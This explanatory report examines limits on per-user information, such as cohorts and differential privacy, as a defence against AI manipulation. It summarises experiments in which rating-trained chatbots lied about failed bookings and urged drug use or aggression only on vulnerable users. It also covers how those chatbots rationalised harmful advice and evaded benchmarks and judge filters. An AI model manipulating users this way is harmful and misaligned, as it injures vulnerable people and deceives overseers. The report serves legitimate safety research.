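# Limiting what AI systems know about each user as a defense against manipulation

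## What it means to cap what a system knows about each user

An information cap limits how finely an AI system's output may depend on who the user is. Chatbots, advertising systems and recommenders (systems that choose which posts, products or videos each user sees) often hold detailed records of their users. These records make the service more useful, but they may also make manipulation easier, because people have different weak points. Under a cap, the system gets only coarse or noisy information about each person, such as a group label instead of a profile. Most techniques for doing this come from privacy research, and whether they also reduce manipulation is a separate question.

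Two assistants receive the same message from someone who wonders whether to put their savings into a brother-in-law's restaurant. One has no record of the person and gives everyone who types those words the same list of things to check before investing. The other has a profile built from months of earlier conversations, which shows that the user retires in four years, hates family quarrels, and gives high ratings to replies that agree with what they have already half decided. The second assistant can give better advice by using the retirement date, which matters a lot to the answer. It can also use the taste for agreement to give worse advice that the user will like more. Both are examples of conditioning, which means letting a system's output depend on some piece of information about the user.

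### Manipulation and persuasion

Persuasion is any deliberate change of belief or behavior through communication, whether manipulative or not. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or ignorance rather than by giving them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, similarly contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the listener's scrutiny. The study also distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

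Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Many proposals make secrecy its defining feature, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that experts often use the term for influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples, since most people consider them manipulative and their targets can hardly fail to notice them. Other definitions require an intention to manipulate, which is hard to apply to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses intent as one possible element of a definition, along with incentives, covertness and harm, but focuses mainly on systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. A definition based on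 exploitation requires neither secrecy nor intent.

The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation leaves a wide middle ground. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who uses rational persuasion by citing the proven health benefits of exercise. If the coach also exploits the client's shame about their body, that part is manipulation, and one training session may well contain both.

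For an information cap, the more important division is between targeted manipulation, which a system uses only on the people it works on, and uniform manipulation, which works well enough on average to use on everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports examples of both in chatbots trained on the ratings of simulated users. In a therapy setting, the manipulation was targeted. The chatbot came to encourage drug use or violence when a user's background suggested they would welcome it, and went on giving sound advice to the others. The uniform example came from a booking setting, where the chatbot told users that a booking had succeeded after the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error, so the lie worked whatever their character. A cap on personal information would do nothing to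 prevent this kind of manipulation.

### Why training on user responses can produce manipulation

Suppose a developer trains a system to get clicks, purchases or thumbs-up. The system's outputs vary, and training makes the kinds that score higher more common. The score doesn't record why a user responded, so a click from someone who found what they needed counts the same as a click from someone who could not stop scrolling. When exploiting a user's weakness scores higher than serving the user well, training makes exploitation more common, even if nobody at the company wants it or knows about it.

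In Carroll and colleagues' causal diagrams, a system has an incentive to influence users when a path runs from its action, through the user's beliefs, moods or habits, to its reward. In their example, a recommender rewarded for engagement steers people into a long video series, and they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. The diagrams show only that influence would increase the reward. A system with little data or weak training may never discover the tactic. The time span over which the developer adds up the reward also matters, because a recommender can't make someone addicted with a single video, but one optimized over many steps might do so gradually.

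User ratings are a poor guard against manipulation. Williams and colleagues give three reasons. People like to hear their views confirmed, they rate a conversation before its consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the chatbot has done. The first two vary a good deal from person to person, but the third affects nearly everyone. Exploitable users, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", are those the system can lead by harmful means to give the response that earns it reward.

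Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update's training included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the ratings probably made the problem worse. The small group of users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it, as one would expect if the ratings were at fault. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed.

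### Cohorts, k-anonymity and differential privacy

The simplest cap is to sort users into groups, called cohorts, and require the system to treat everyone in a cohort alike. In the restaurant example, the assistant might be told only that the person is between 50 and 64 and lives in a city. Everyone in that cohort who sends the same message then gets the same reply, or the same chances of each reply.

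k-anonymity is a rule about how small such groups may be: at least k people must share any record or label that the system sees. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, introduced it for the release of medical and other personal data. Removing names was not enough, because by Sweeney's estimate 87% of the US population had a probably unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth. Under the rule, a data holder blurs such details until each combination occurs at least k times. Sweeney illustrates it with a table of eleven patients and k = 2, which lists each person's race, birth year, gender, partial ZIP code and medical problem. Two of the patients are Black women born in 1965 whose ZIP codes begin with 0213. Nobody can tell their records apart. Both records say hypertension, though, so anyone who knows that a woman fits the description also knows her diagnosis.

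This gap is serious for protection against manipulation because a system can exploit a user's weakness without having the user's name. A cohort of a million people who recently searched for help with gambling debts would satisfy k-anonymity with k equal to a million, but its label would be more valuable to a manipulative advertiser than most names.

Differential privacy works on probabilities instead of group sizes. As Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it, a randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

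Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the person's data make no difference. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is about 148. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains that a smaller budget gives more privacy but less accurate results.

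Standard differential privacy covers only a person's contribution to a pool of data. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even without her data in the study, so differential privacy has not failed. By the same logic, a chatbot trained with differential privacy could learn that lonely people respond to flattery and then flatter the next lonely user.

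A cap on manipulation has to compare users with one another, and the local version of differential privacy does this. *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from 2023, states it as the same inequality for any two values x and x′ of a single person's data. Here, x is one user's profile, x′ is another's, and the output is the assistant's reply. If e^ε = 3 and the assistant has a 30% probability of urging one user to invest, it must have at least a 10% probability of urging any other user who sends the same message to invest, so it cannot reserve the tactic for the people it works on. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148 and the minimum falls to 0.2%, which leaves very little protection.

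Local privacy severely limits personalization. Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, studied systems that learn by trial and error which action suits which user. They showed that under ordinary differential privacy, the shortfall against the best possible choices grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the system never becomes good at personalizing. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) gives the intuition that every action must keep some minimum probability forever, even actions the system already knows are bad for this user.

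Shariff and Sheffet therefore used "joint" differential privacy, which hides each person's data from the other users but lets that person's own recommendation depend on it freely. This is a sensible way to stop leaks between users, but it does very little to prevent manipulation, because a user would be manipulated through their own recommendation.

### Where a cap can sit

A company can apply a cap when it collects data, when it trains the system, when the system receives information about the current user, or when the system sends its output.

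The most obvious step is to collect less data, but this has a weakness that individuals cannot fix themselves. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett point out in *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms of Platform Personalization* that platforms can use data from similar people to infer what a person never disclosed. A cap on training faces Mary's problem.

A cap on what the system receives about the current user comes closer to limiting what it knows about that user. If the cap uses differential privacy, no later computation can weaken the guarantee, provided that it draws only on the protected data. But the system may also learn from other sources, such as the conversation itself. A user who writes three paragraphs about a divorce reveals a great deal that was never in the profile. A cap on the output avoids this problem because it limits how much replies may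 differ between users, whatever the system knows. However, the loss in performance that Shariff and Sheffet found applies in full to this kind of cap.

The unit of protection also matters at any of these points. *How to DP-fy ML* describes a case in which the guarantee is ε = 2 for each training example and one person may contribute up to 20 examples. The guarantee for the person as a whole is then only ε = 40. The factor e^40 is more than 10^17, which is too large to be a practical limit.

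### Privacy is a different goal

Privacy engineering mostly deals with who else might see a person's data. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues mainly associate privacy with the outgoing flow, in which data pass from users to platforms, and manipulation with the incoming flow, in which platforms send personalized content back. An assistant that runs entirely on its owner's phone, with an encrypted profile that no employee or hacker can read, has excellent privacy but may still use the profile to manipulate its owner. Conversely, a news site might keep a full file on every reader, at great risk if someone steals it, and show all of them the same front page. Those readers have poor privacy, but the site is not using the page to manipulate any of them selectively.

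### The argument for a cap

The best argument for a cap is that it does not depend on anyone recognizing manipulation, which is hard to do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate, and they think precautions are probably warranted. A cap restricts the information a system has about each user. Engineers can specify that limit in advance, and it applies equally to tactics nobody has thought of yet.

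A cap also changes what training rewards. Suppose an honest reply earns a thumbs-up from 80 users in 100, and a harmful one from only 5 of the remaining 20. A system that can identify those 5 does best by giving them the harmful reply and everyone else the honest one, for 85 thumbs-up. If it cannot tell users apart, the harmful reply earns 5 thumbs-up against the honest reply's 80, and training will eliminate it. Any manipulation that survives must earn enough approval across the whole group. It is also easier to catch, because a tester posing as an ordinary user will get the same replies as vulnerable users. The amount of protection a given cap provides has to be calculated, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

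The argument has conditions, and three questions bring them out in any particular case.

1. Does the manipulation need individual information? The false booking confirmation did not. If most harmful influence is of that sort, even a perfect cap will achieve little.

2. Does the cap really remove that information? In the example above, the result depends on the 5 exploitable users being mixed in with the other 95. If a cohort label gathers them together, or their own messages give them away, the system is back to 85.

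3. What useful service is lost? Dwork's Mary pays higher premiums once the link between smoking and cancer is known, but she also joins a program to quit. A cap that hides her smoking from a system that would exploit it hides it equally from one that would help her. The loss varies a lot between services. A weather forecast needs little more than a rough location, while advice about a new medicine can be dangerous from an assistant that does not know what else the person takes.

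## How much manipulation a cap can prevent

A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose a system has two possible replies to a message, one honest and one exploitative. A share p of the people who send that message are exploitable. The exploitative reply earns g more reward than the honest one with these people and l less with everyone else. The model and its arithmetic are original to this report, but the theorems that extend it come from the sources cited with them.

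### The pooling condition

A system that can recognize exploitable users gives the exploitative reply only to them. If they make up a fraction p of all users and the system gains g from each, its average gain per user is p·g. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so the system gains from exploiting even a very small minority.

Now suppose a cap forces the system to treat everyone alike. If it switches to the exploitative reply, it gains g with a share p of users and loses l with the rest. Training therefore favors the switch only if

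p·g > (1 − p)·l, or equivalently g/l > (1 − p)/p.

This is the pooling condition. In one of Williams and colleagues' training experiments, 2% of the simulated users were exploitable. At p = 2%, the right-hand side is 0.98/0.02, or 49, so the gain from each exploitable user must be more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. If the exploitative reply wins one extra thumbs-up from every exploitable user, it meets the condition only if it loses fewer than about two thumbs-up per hundred ordinary users.

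Whether a tactic meets that threshold depends largely on l. A reply that urges someone to stop taking their medication would put off most people, so l is large and pooling removes the tactic. A little extra flattery might barely bother the users it doesn't work on, so l is small and even a ratio of 49 is easy to reach. Pooling is therefore much better at stopping drastic tactics than mild ones.

A cap prevents the most manipulation when people's weaknesses differ. Suppose there are fifty exploitative replies, each of which works on a different 2% of users. A system that can tell users apart can exploit all of them. Under the cap, a reply is worth using only if the system gains more from the 2% it works on than it loses on the other 98%. If the gain per exploited user is never more than 49 times the loss per other user, the system exploits nobody.

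With cohorts, the relevant p is the share of exploitable users within each cohort. In a cohort where 60% are exploitable, an exploitative reply yields a net gain if g exceeds two thirds of l. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are exploitable, and a label identifies a cohort of 25 that contains 15 of them. If g and l are equal, the exploitative reply yields a net gain only in that cohort. It reaches three quarters of the exploitable users, along with 10 ordinary users who have the same label. The other 5 exploitable users are safer than they were without cohorts, because in their cohort of 975 g must exceed 194 times l, up from 49 times. Both cohorts satisfy k-anonymity with k = 25, because k-anonymity does not limit p.

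Messages sort people too. Among those who type "I can't stop betting", p may be high, and a cap on profiles leaves it there.

At p = 99%, the gain need only exceed about a hundredth of the loss, and a cap does practically nothing. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a case like this. A platform offers products to a user who learns their quality only slowly, and some of the products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are. As Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains, the platform learns which products are glossy from the experiences of other, similar users, so it can mislead a newcomer about whom it knows very little. In the model, consumers benefit from the platform's AI when the gloss wears off quickly and lose when it lasts.

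### A bound from the amount of information

Real systems choose among countless replies, and users have more than one weakness. Information theory gives a bound that covers any number of either. Consider everyone who sends the same message. Let U stand for everything about the user, A for the reply, and f(U, A) for a score between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the reply influences that user in the direction the system's reward favors. The mutual information between user and reply is

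I(U; A) = Σ P(u, a) · ln [ P(u, a) / (P(u)·P(a)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of user and reply. It is zero if the reply reveals nothing about who received it. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The bound takes three steps.

1. Record all the replies that the system gives, then shuffle them and deal them out to the same users at random. Each reply is exactly as common as before, but who gets it no longer depends on who they are. The shuffled system is therefore a uniform policy, and its average influence is at most that of the best uniform policy.

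2. It follows that targeting adds no more to the best uniform policy than the difference in average influence between the real system and the shuffled one.

3. For a score between 0 and 1, that difference is at most the total variation distance between the two systems, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Between the real pairing of users with replies and the shuffled one, D is by definition I(U; A).

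Put together:

average influence ≤ influence of the best uniform policy + √(I/2).

If replies carry 0.02 nats about the user, for example, targeting can add at most √0.01 = 0.1 to the average score.

The shuffling argument in the first two steps is simple but original to this report. The third step is a known result. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proved it in a more general form to study overfitting, where a trained model depends too closely on its training data. For a score from 0 to 1, the paper's lemma gives exactly √(I/2).

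To use the bound, a designer has to know that a cap keeps I small. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the system sees only a capped signal Z, then I(U; A) ≤ I(U; Z), however capable the system is. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) apply the inequality to personal assistants in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*. A better model can make better use of its observations of a user, including the user's own requests, but its actions cannot depend on the user more closely than those observations allow.

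Talebirad and colleagues want assistants to observe more, because the same ceiling limits how well an assistant can fit its help to the person. The derivation is the same if f measures how useful a reply is instead of how much it influences the person. In their example, an assistant with a rich user model could help a student notice that they have been drifting from their goals for weeks, but a platform with other aims could use the same model to target advertising based on that drift.

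A closely related bound applies when people manipulate the system. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling, and offers more to those who seem reluctant. Someone who would cycle anyway can pose as reluctant to get a larger payment. The paper uses the data-processing and Pinsker inequalities to show that the gain from posing is at most R·√(D/2), where R is the range of possible payoffs and D measures how differently the regulator treats the real and the pretended profile. It also shows that D grows at most in proportion to the number of past interactions.

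Information about a user builds up in a similar way. If each conversation reveals at most 0.02 nats beyond what the earlier ones revealed, the bound is 0.1 after one conversation. After a hundred, it is √(100 × 0.02 / 2) = 1, the top of the scale, so there is no longer any guarantee. A system with a cap on each conversation therefore also needs a cap on what it carries over from one to the next.

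### Why the subject of the information matters

A label with k possible values carries at most ln k nats. Google's FLoC, a plan to target advertising at groups of browsers, had 33,872 cohorts, so a cohort label could carry up to 10.4 nats (15 bits). The bound is then √5.2, or about 2.3, which rules nothing out because the scale ends at 1. The bound stops being informative at 2 nats, and eight cohorts of equal size are enough to exceed that.

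A different inequality does not help much. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) lists √(1 − e^(−D)), which never exceeds 1, as an alternative to Pinsker's √(D/2). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is tighter than Pinsker's when D exceeds about 1.594 nats. For 33,872 equal cohorts, however, it gives a bound above 0.9999, which still rules out almost nothing.

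An empty bound does not prove that 33,872 cohorts are dangerous, only that their number guarantees nothing. Small amounts of information raise the opposite problem. To flag a 2% minority, a system needs one yes-or-no label per user, and because the answer is nearly always no, the label carries only

−0.02·log₂(0.02) − 0.98·log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits

per user. That is enough to target every exploitable user in the model and nobody else. A birthday without the year carries about 8.5 bits, some sixty times as much, and is of little use to a manipulator.

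The bound holds for the flag. It allows targeting to raise the average score by up to 0.22, while exploiting 2% of users can raise it by at most 0.02. But an average over all users is a poor measure of harm that falls entirely on a few of them. To lower the bound to 0.02, a designer would have to limit the information to 0.0008 nats per user, which is less than a hundredth of what the flag carries and would rule out almost all personalization.

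So a limit on the amount of information is too loose if it is generous and gives up too much if it is strict. Limiting information about the user's weaknesses, V, would make more sense. If the influence of a reply depends on the user only through V, the same derivation works with I(V; A) in place of I(U; A), and the bound becomes √(I(V; A)/2). A system could then know a great deal about a person, including their birthday, as long as this knowledge reveals almost nothing about V.

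But someone has to decide what counts as V. Gambling debts are an obvious candidate, but a harmless-looking combination of shopping hours and music choices might predict the same weakness. Using a list of weaknesses therefore gives up part of a cap's main advantage, which is that nobody has to recognize manipulation in advance.

### Differential privacy at the moment of reply

Differential privacy avoids the need for a list, because it limits what a signal reveals about every attribute at once. Suppose that everything the system learns about the current user, apart from the message itself, first passes through a procedure that satisfies ε-local differential privacy. Since later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, it carries over to the reply. Among people who send the same message,

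P(harmful reply | exploitable user) ≤ e^ε × P(harmful reply | any other user).

At ε = 0.5, an exploitable user is at most 1.65 times as likely as anyone else to get the harmful reply. At ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 times.

This is useful in testing. Suppose testers who pose as ordinary users find that at most one reply in 10,000 is harmful. With ε = 0.5, exploitable users get at most 1.65 harmful replies in 10,000, even if the testers don't know who these users are. With ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 in 10,000, or nearly 30%, so the testers learn little about how often these users get harmful replies.

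The guarantee also changes the pooling condition in a simple way. The best the system can do is to give the harmful reply to exploitable users e^ε times as often as to others, so exploitation pays only if

e^ε·p·g > (1 − p)·l.

No signal can multiply the odds that a user is exploitable by more than e^ε, which limits the proportion of exploitable users in any group the system can single out. The table gives the results for p = 2%.

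| Privacy budget ε | Factor e^ε | Largest share of exploitable users in any group the system can single out | Gain needed per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% | 18 |
| 5 | 148 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 98% | 0.016 |

Randomized response, a survey technique, shows how noise produces these figures. It releases a yes-or-no fact correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise releases the opposite answer. At ε = 0.5, the answer is correct 62% of the time. If the fact is whether a user is exploitable, and 2% of users are, then 38% of the other users are wrongly flagged. They far outnumber the exploitable users who are correctly flagged, so only 3.3% of flagged users are exploitable. At ε = 8, false answers are so rare that the flag is nearly perfect.

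Differential privacy is also stricter than a limit on mutual information alone. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié, 2012) proves that an ε-private signal carries at most ε nats about the user, whatever else the system knows. At ε = 0.5 that is up to half a nat, five times what it takes to flag the 2%, so a cap of half a nat would allow the flag. But the flag would make one reply far more likely for some users than for others, which differential privacy at ε = 0.5 forbids however rare those users are.

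The starting odds still matter. If the system can tell from a message alone that its sender has a 60% chance of being exploitable, a signal with ε = 0.5 can raise that chance to 71%, but the system already had plenty of reason to exploit the sender before it saw the signal.

Experiments on advertising give some idea of how much a cap would reduce the benefits of personalization. In *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations*, Apple researchers protected users' privacy by adding the noise to the choice of advertisement itself. The company's server could then count exactly how often each advertisement appeared without learning much about who had seen it. They noted that most private recommenders protect data only in training and use the user's raw data to make recommendations. In their simulations, ε = 1 gave worse results than no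 personalization at all, while ε = 5 came close to full personalization.

Those results are discouraging when compared with the table, because at the budget where personalization worked well, a system could single out a group that is 75% exploitable. But how much the noise degrades personalization depends heavily on the number of options. With randomized response at ε = 1, the best match appears less than 3% of the time when there are 100 advertisements and 73% of the time when there are two. The researchers got better results by first cutting the list of candidates to a moderate length without using personal data. A service that needs only one or two facts about its users could perhaps work with a much smaller budget than an advertising system.

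### How budgets add up

A privacy budget covers one release of information. If a system receives several noisy signals about the same person, their budgets add up, as Banerjee and colleagues note. If an assistant gets a new signal with ε = 0.1 every week, the limit is e^0.1, or about 1.11, after the first signal. After a year, the total budget is 5.2 and the limit is e^5.2, or about 181. From week 39, when the total passes 3.89, the guarantee no longer rules out exploiting a 2% minority, even when g is no larger than l.

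The factor of 181 is a ceiling, and the typical leak can be much smaller. Suppose the weekly signal is a randomized response about whether the user is exploitable. At ε = 0.1, each report is true 52.5% of the time, so an exploitable user can expect about 27 "yes" reports in a year and an ordinary user about 25. For a typical exploitable user, a year of reports multiplies the odds that they are exploitable by only about 1.3. By chance, the odds rise at least sixfold for about one exploitable user in forty. They would rise by a factor of 181 only if all 52 reports were "yes".

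Privacy researchers have a rule that takes advantage of this. Shariff and Sheffet cite a version in which the total budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases when each budget is small. In exchange it allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the usual limit:

P(harmful reply | exploitable user) ≤ e^ε × P(harmful reply | any other user) + δ.

A nonzero δ can allow manipulation by itself. If δ = 0.001, exploitable users may get a harmful reply one time in a thousand even if nobody else ever does, so a tester who poses as an ordinary user could see nothing wrong. Designers who rely on this rule should set δ far below the rate of harm they will accept.

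The company can also avoid this growth altogether by adding noise to the profile once, deleting the original, and letting the assistant use the same noisy copy every week. Because all later use relies on that single release, the budget stays the same. The drawback is that errors in the copy remain unless the user corrects them, and every correction gives the assistant new information about the user. For example, if the copy wrongly lists the user as a vegetarian, the assistant will keep suggesting vegetarian meals until the user reveals that they eat meat.

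### Why private training leaves users exposed

The discussion so far concerns privacy between the user and the system that replies to them. Companies more often apply differential privacy elsewhere, where its guarantee does not cover manipulation at all.

Central differential privacy, the standard version, protects only what each person contributes to the pooled data. An AI system trained under it may still receive the current user's full profile and use it without restriction in its replies. In the small model, such a system can give the exploitative reply to every exploitable user and no one else, whatever value of ε was used in training.

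Adding noise to each person's data before it leaves their device doesn't change this if the company uses the noisy data only for training. Banerjee and colleagues design such a system, which uses noisy ratings to group similar films and publishes the groups. Users then work out their own recommendations from the groups and their real viewing histories. The company learns little about anyone, as intended. But if the published groups favored films that exploit some taste or weakness, the recommendations would still reach the people who have it.

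Joint differential privacy has the same gap by design, because it exempts each person's own recommendation. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for a mechanism that recommends an action to each of many players after they report their preferences. In one example, people choose between the beach and the mountains. A useful recommendation depends on the person's preference, so it reveals that preference to anyone who sees it. Kearns and colleagues exempt the recommendation because only that person sees it. The protection against other players is strong, since it holds even if they all pool what they know.

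Joint differential privacy does not limit manipulation. A system could look only at the current user's profile and give every exploitable user the exploitative reply. Because no user's profile would affect another user's reply, the system would satisfy joint differential privacy with ε = 0, the strictest possible value.

Research on systems that learn from their users has mostly kept the exemption, because Shariff and Sheffet showed that such systems cannot personalize well without it. Their proof covers budgets below ln 2, which corresponds to a factor of 2. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) and Sarmasarkar's *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) both adopt joint differential privacy to avoid this result. But joint privacy, unlike local privacy, assumes that users trust the algorithm, as *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling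 for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) points out, and someone worried about manipulation has no reason to make that assumption.

Shuffling is a compromise between the local and central versions. Each device adds a little noise to its data, and a trusted intermediary mixes up the messages from many devices before the company sees them. The company cannot tell who sent which message, so a little noise gives strong privacy. The Apple researchers propose shuffling for their advertising system so that it can run at ε = 5 and still reveal little to the server. But shuffling doesn't change what the user sees, because the device chooses the advertisement before the messages are mixed. The device may still be 148 times as likely to show a harmful advertisement to an exploitable user as to anyone else.

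| Where differential privacy applies | What it protects | Limit on targeting the current user |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pooled data (central) | Each person's contribution to the model | None |
| Training on data that each device has made noisy (local) | Each person's data, even from the company | None, if the reply uses the real profile |
| Everyone's replies except the user's own (joint) | Each person's data from other users | None |
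| The user's own reply, with reports shuffled afterwards | The link between a person and a report | e^ε, with the device's ε before shuffling |
| Everything the system receives about the current user (local) | Each person's data from the system that replies | e^ε, with budgets added up over time |

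## A chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its users

An experiment by Williams and colleagues, posted in November 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, provides the most direct evidence that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and varied the share who were exploitable.

### The training

The experiment had four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger, and the chatbot also received a profile with their age, job, history and character traits. In the booking setting, users wanted a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that only the chatbot could see. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication, and later reported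 what they had done. In the political setting, users asked questions whose wording hinted at their views. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations.

The users were also language models. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did this in the advice setting, because the researchers found Llama too unrealistic there. Written instructions specified which replies each user should prefer. For example, an exploitable user with a spending problem was meant to prefer replies that affirmed the decision to overspend, while an ordinary user with the same problem was meant to prefer replies that advised against overspending.

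In each round of training, the chatbot, which was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, held a batch of conversations, which the simulated users rated. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, using KTO, a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad. The updated chatbot began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

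At first every user was exploitable. The chatbot had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it gave harmful replies in all four settings. It told a recovering addict, nervous about cooking for a food critic, that a small hit of heroin was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents rejection probably wouldn't matter much. The researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Gemma-2, a Google model, and problematic behavior increased in those too. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with Llama's 8 billion. With Gemma-2, the researchers tested for harmful behavior in general, not for the targeting of a minority of users.

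### When few users are exploitable

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to relapse, so for the therapy setting the researchers mixed exploitable users with ordinary ones. The exploitable users' profiles listed traits that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. The chatbot was given no labels showing which users would reward harmful advice, so it could learn this only from the ratings.

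The chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It gave them harmful replies while responding appropriately to the other 98%. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the share of exploitable users shrank. The pooling model predicts this result for a system that can recognize those users.

One pair of replies shows how little information the chatbot needed to change its behavior. Mateo, a restaurant owner, has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to manage his anger. The chatbot received the same message from him with two profiles that differed in only one detail. When the profile said he was receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When it said he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot told him that his staff and family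 were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

In another check, the researchers asked a chatbot trained with 10% exploitable users whether someone who had never tried methamphetamine should use it. The chatbot advised against it. After they added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

### Why standard tests missed it

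Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through three public tests, in which higher scores are worse. The first measures whether answers to quiz questions shift when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution depends on what the user says about it, for instance that they wrote it. The third counts how many toxic completions the model writes for unfinished sentences.

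| Therapy chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that exploited 2% of its users scored about the same as the original on these tests. This is unsurprising, because none of the test questions included a gullible user's profile. A developer could have a judge model read conversations like those used in training, which the researchers found works when the harm is overt. Outside testers don't have those conversations, and even if they had a random sample of 50, there would be about a 36% chance that it included no exploitable user.

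The chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable guide. When the researchers had it write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always defended harmful advice as being for the user's good. It was occasionally franker. In one case, a woman was tempted by a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, and the chatbot wrote that she was easily influenced and that it planned to take advantage of this.

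Security researchers say a model has a backdoor when it behaves normally until a certain cue appears in its input, and then does something harmful. Usually an attacker has planted the cue. In this experiment, ordinary training on ratings produced the same pattern, with a character trait as the cue. Williams and colleagues argue that personalization gone wrong can look just like a backdoor. They suggest that users could, on purpose or by accident, use their own feedback to create a backdoor that would act only on their own profile.

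The comparison helps the case for a cap, because a trait in the profile cannot trigger anything if the system never receives the profile.

### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither changed the chatbot's access to the profile. The first mixed examples of safe behavior from two public data sets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. But they improved the test scores, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the chatbot safer than the original.

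The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version reliably eliminated it, and none was clearly best.

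It failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed the subtler cases, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding an error was an example of deception.

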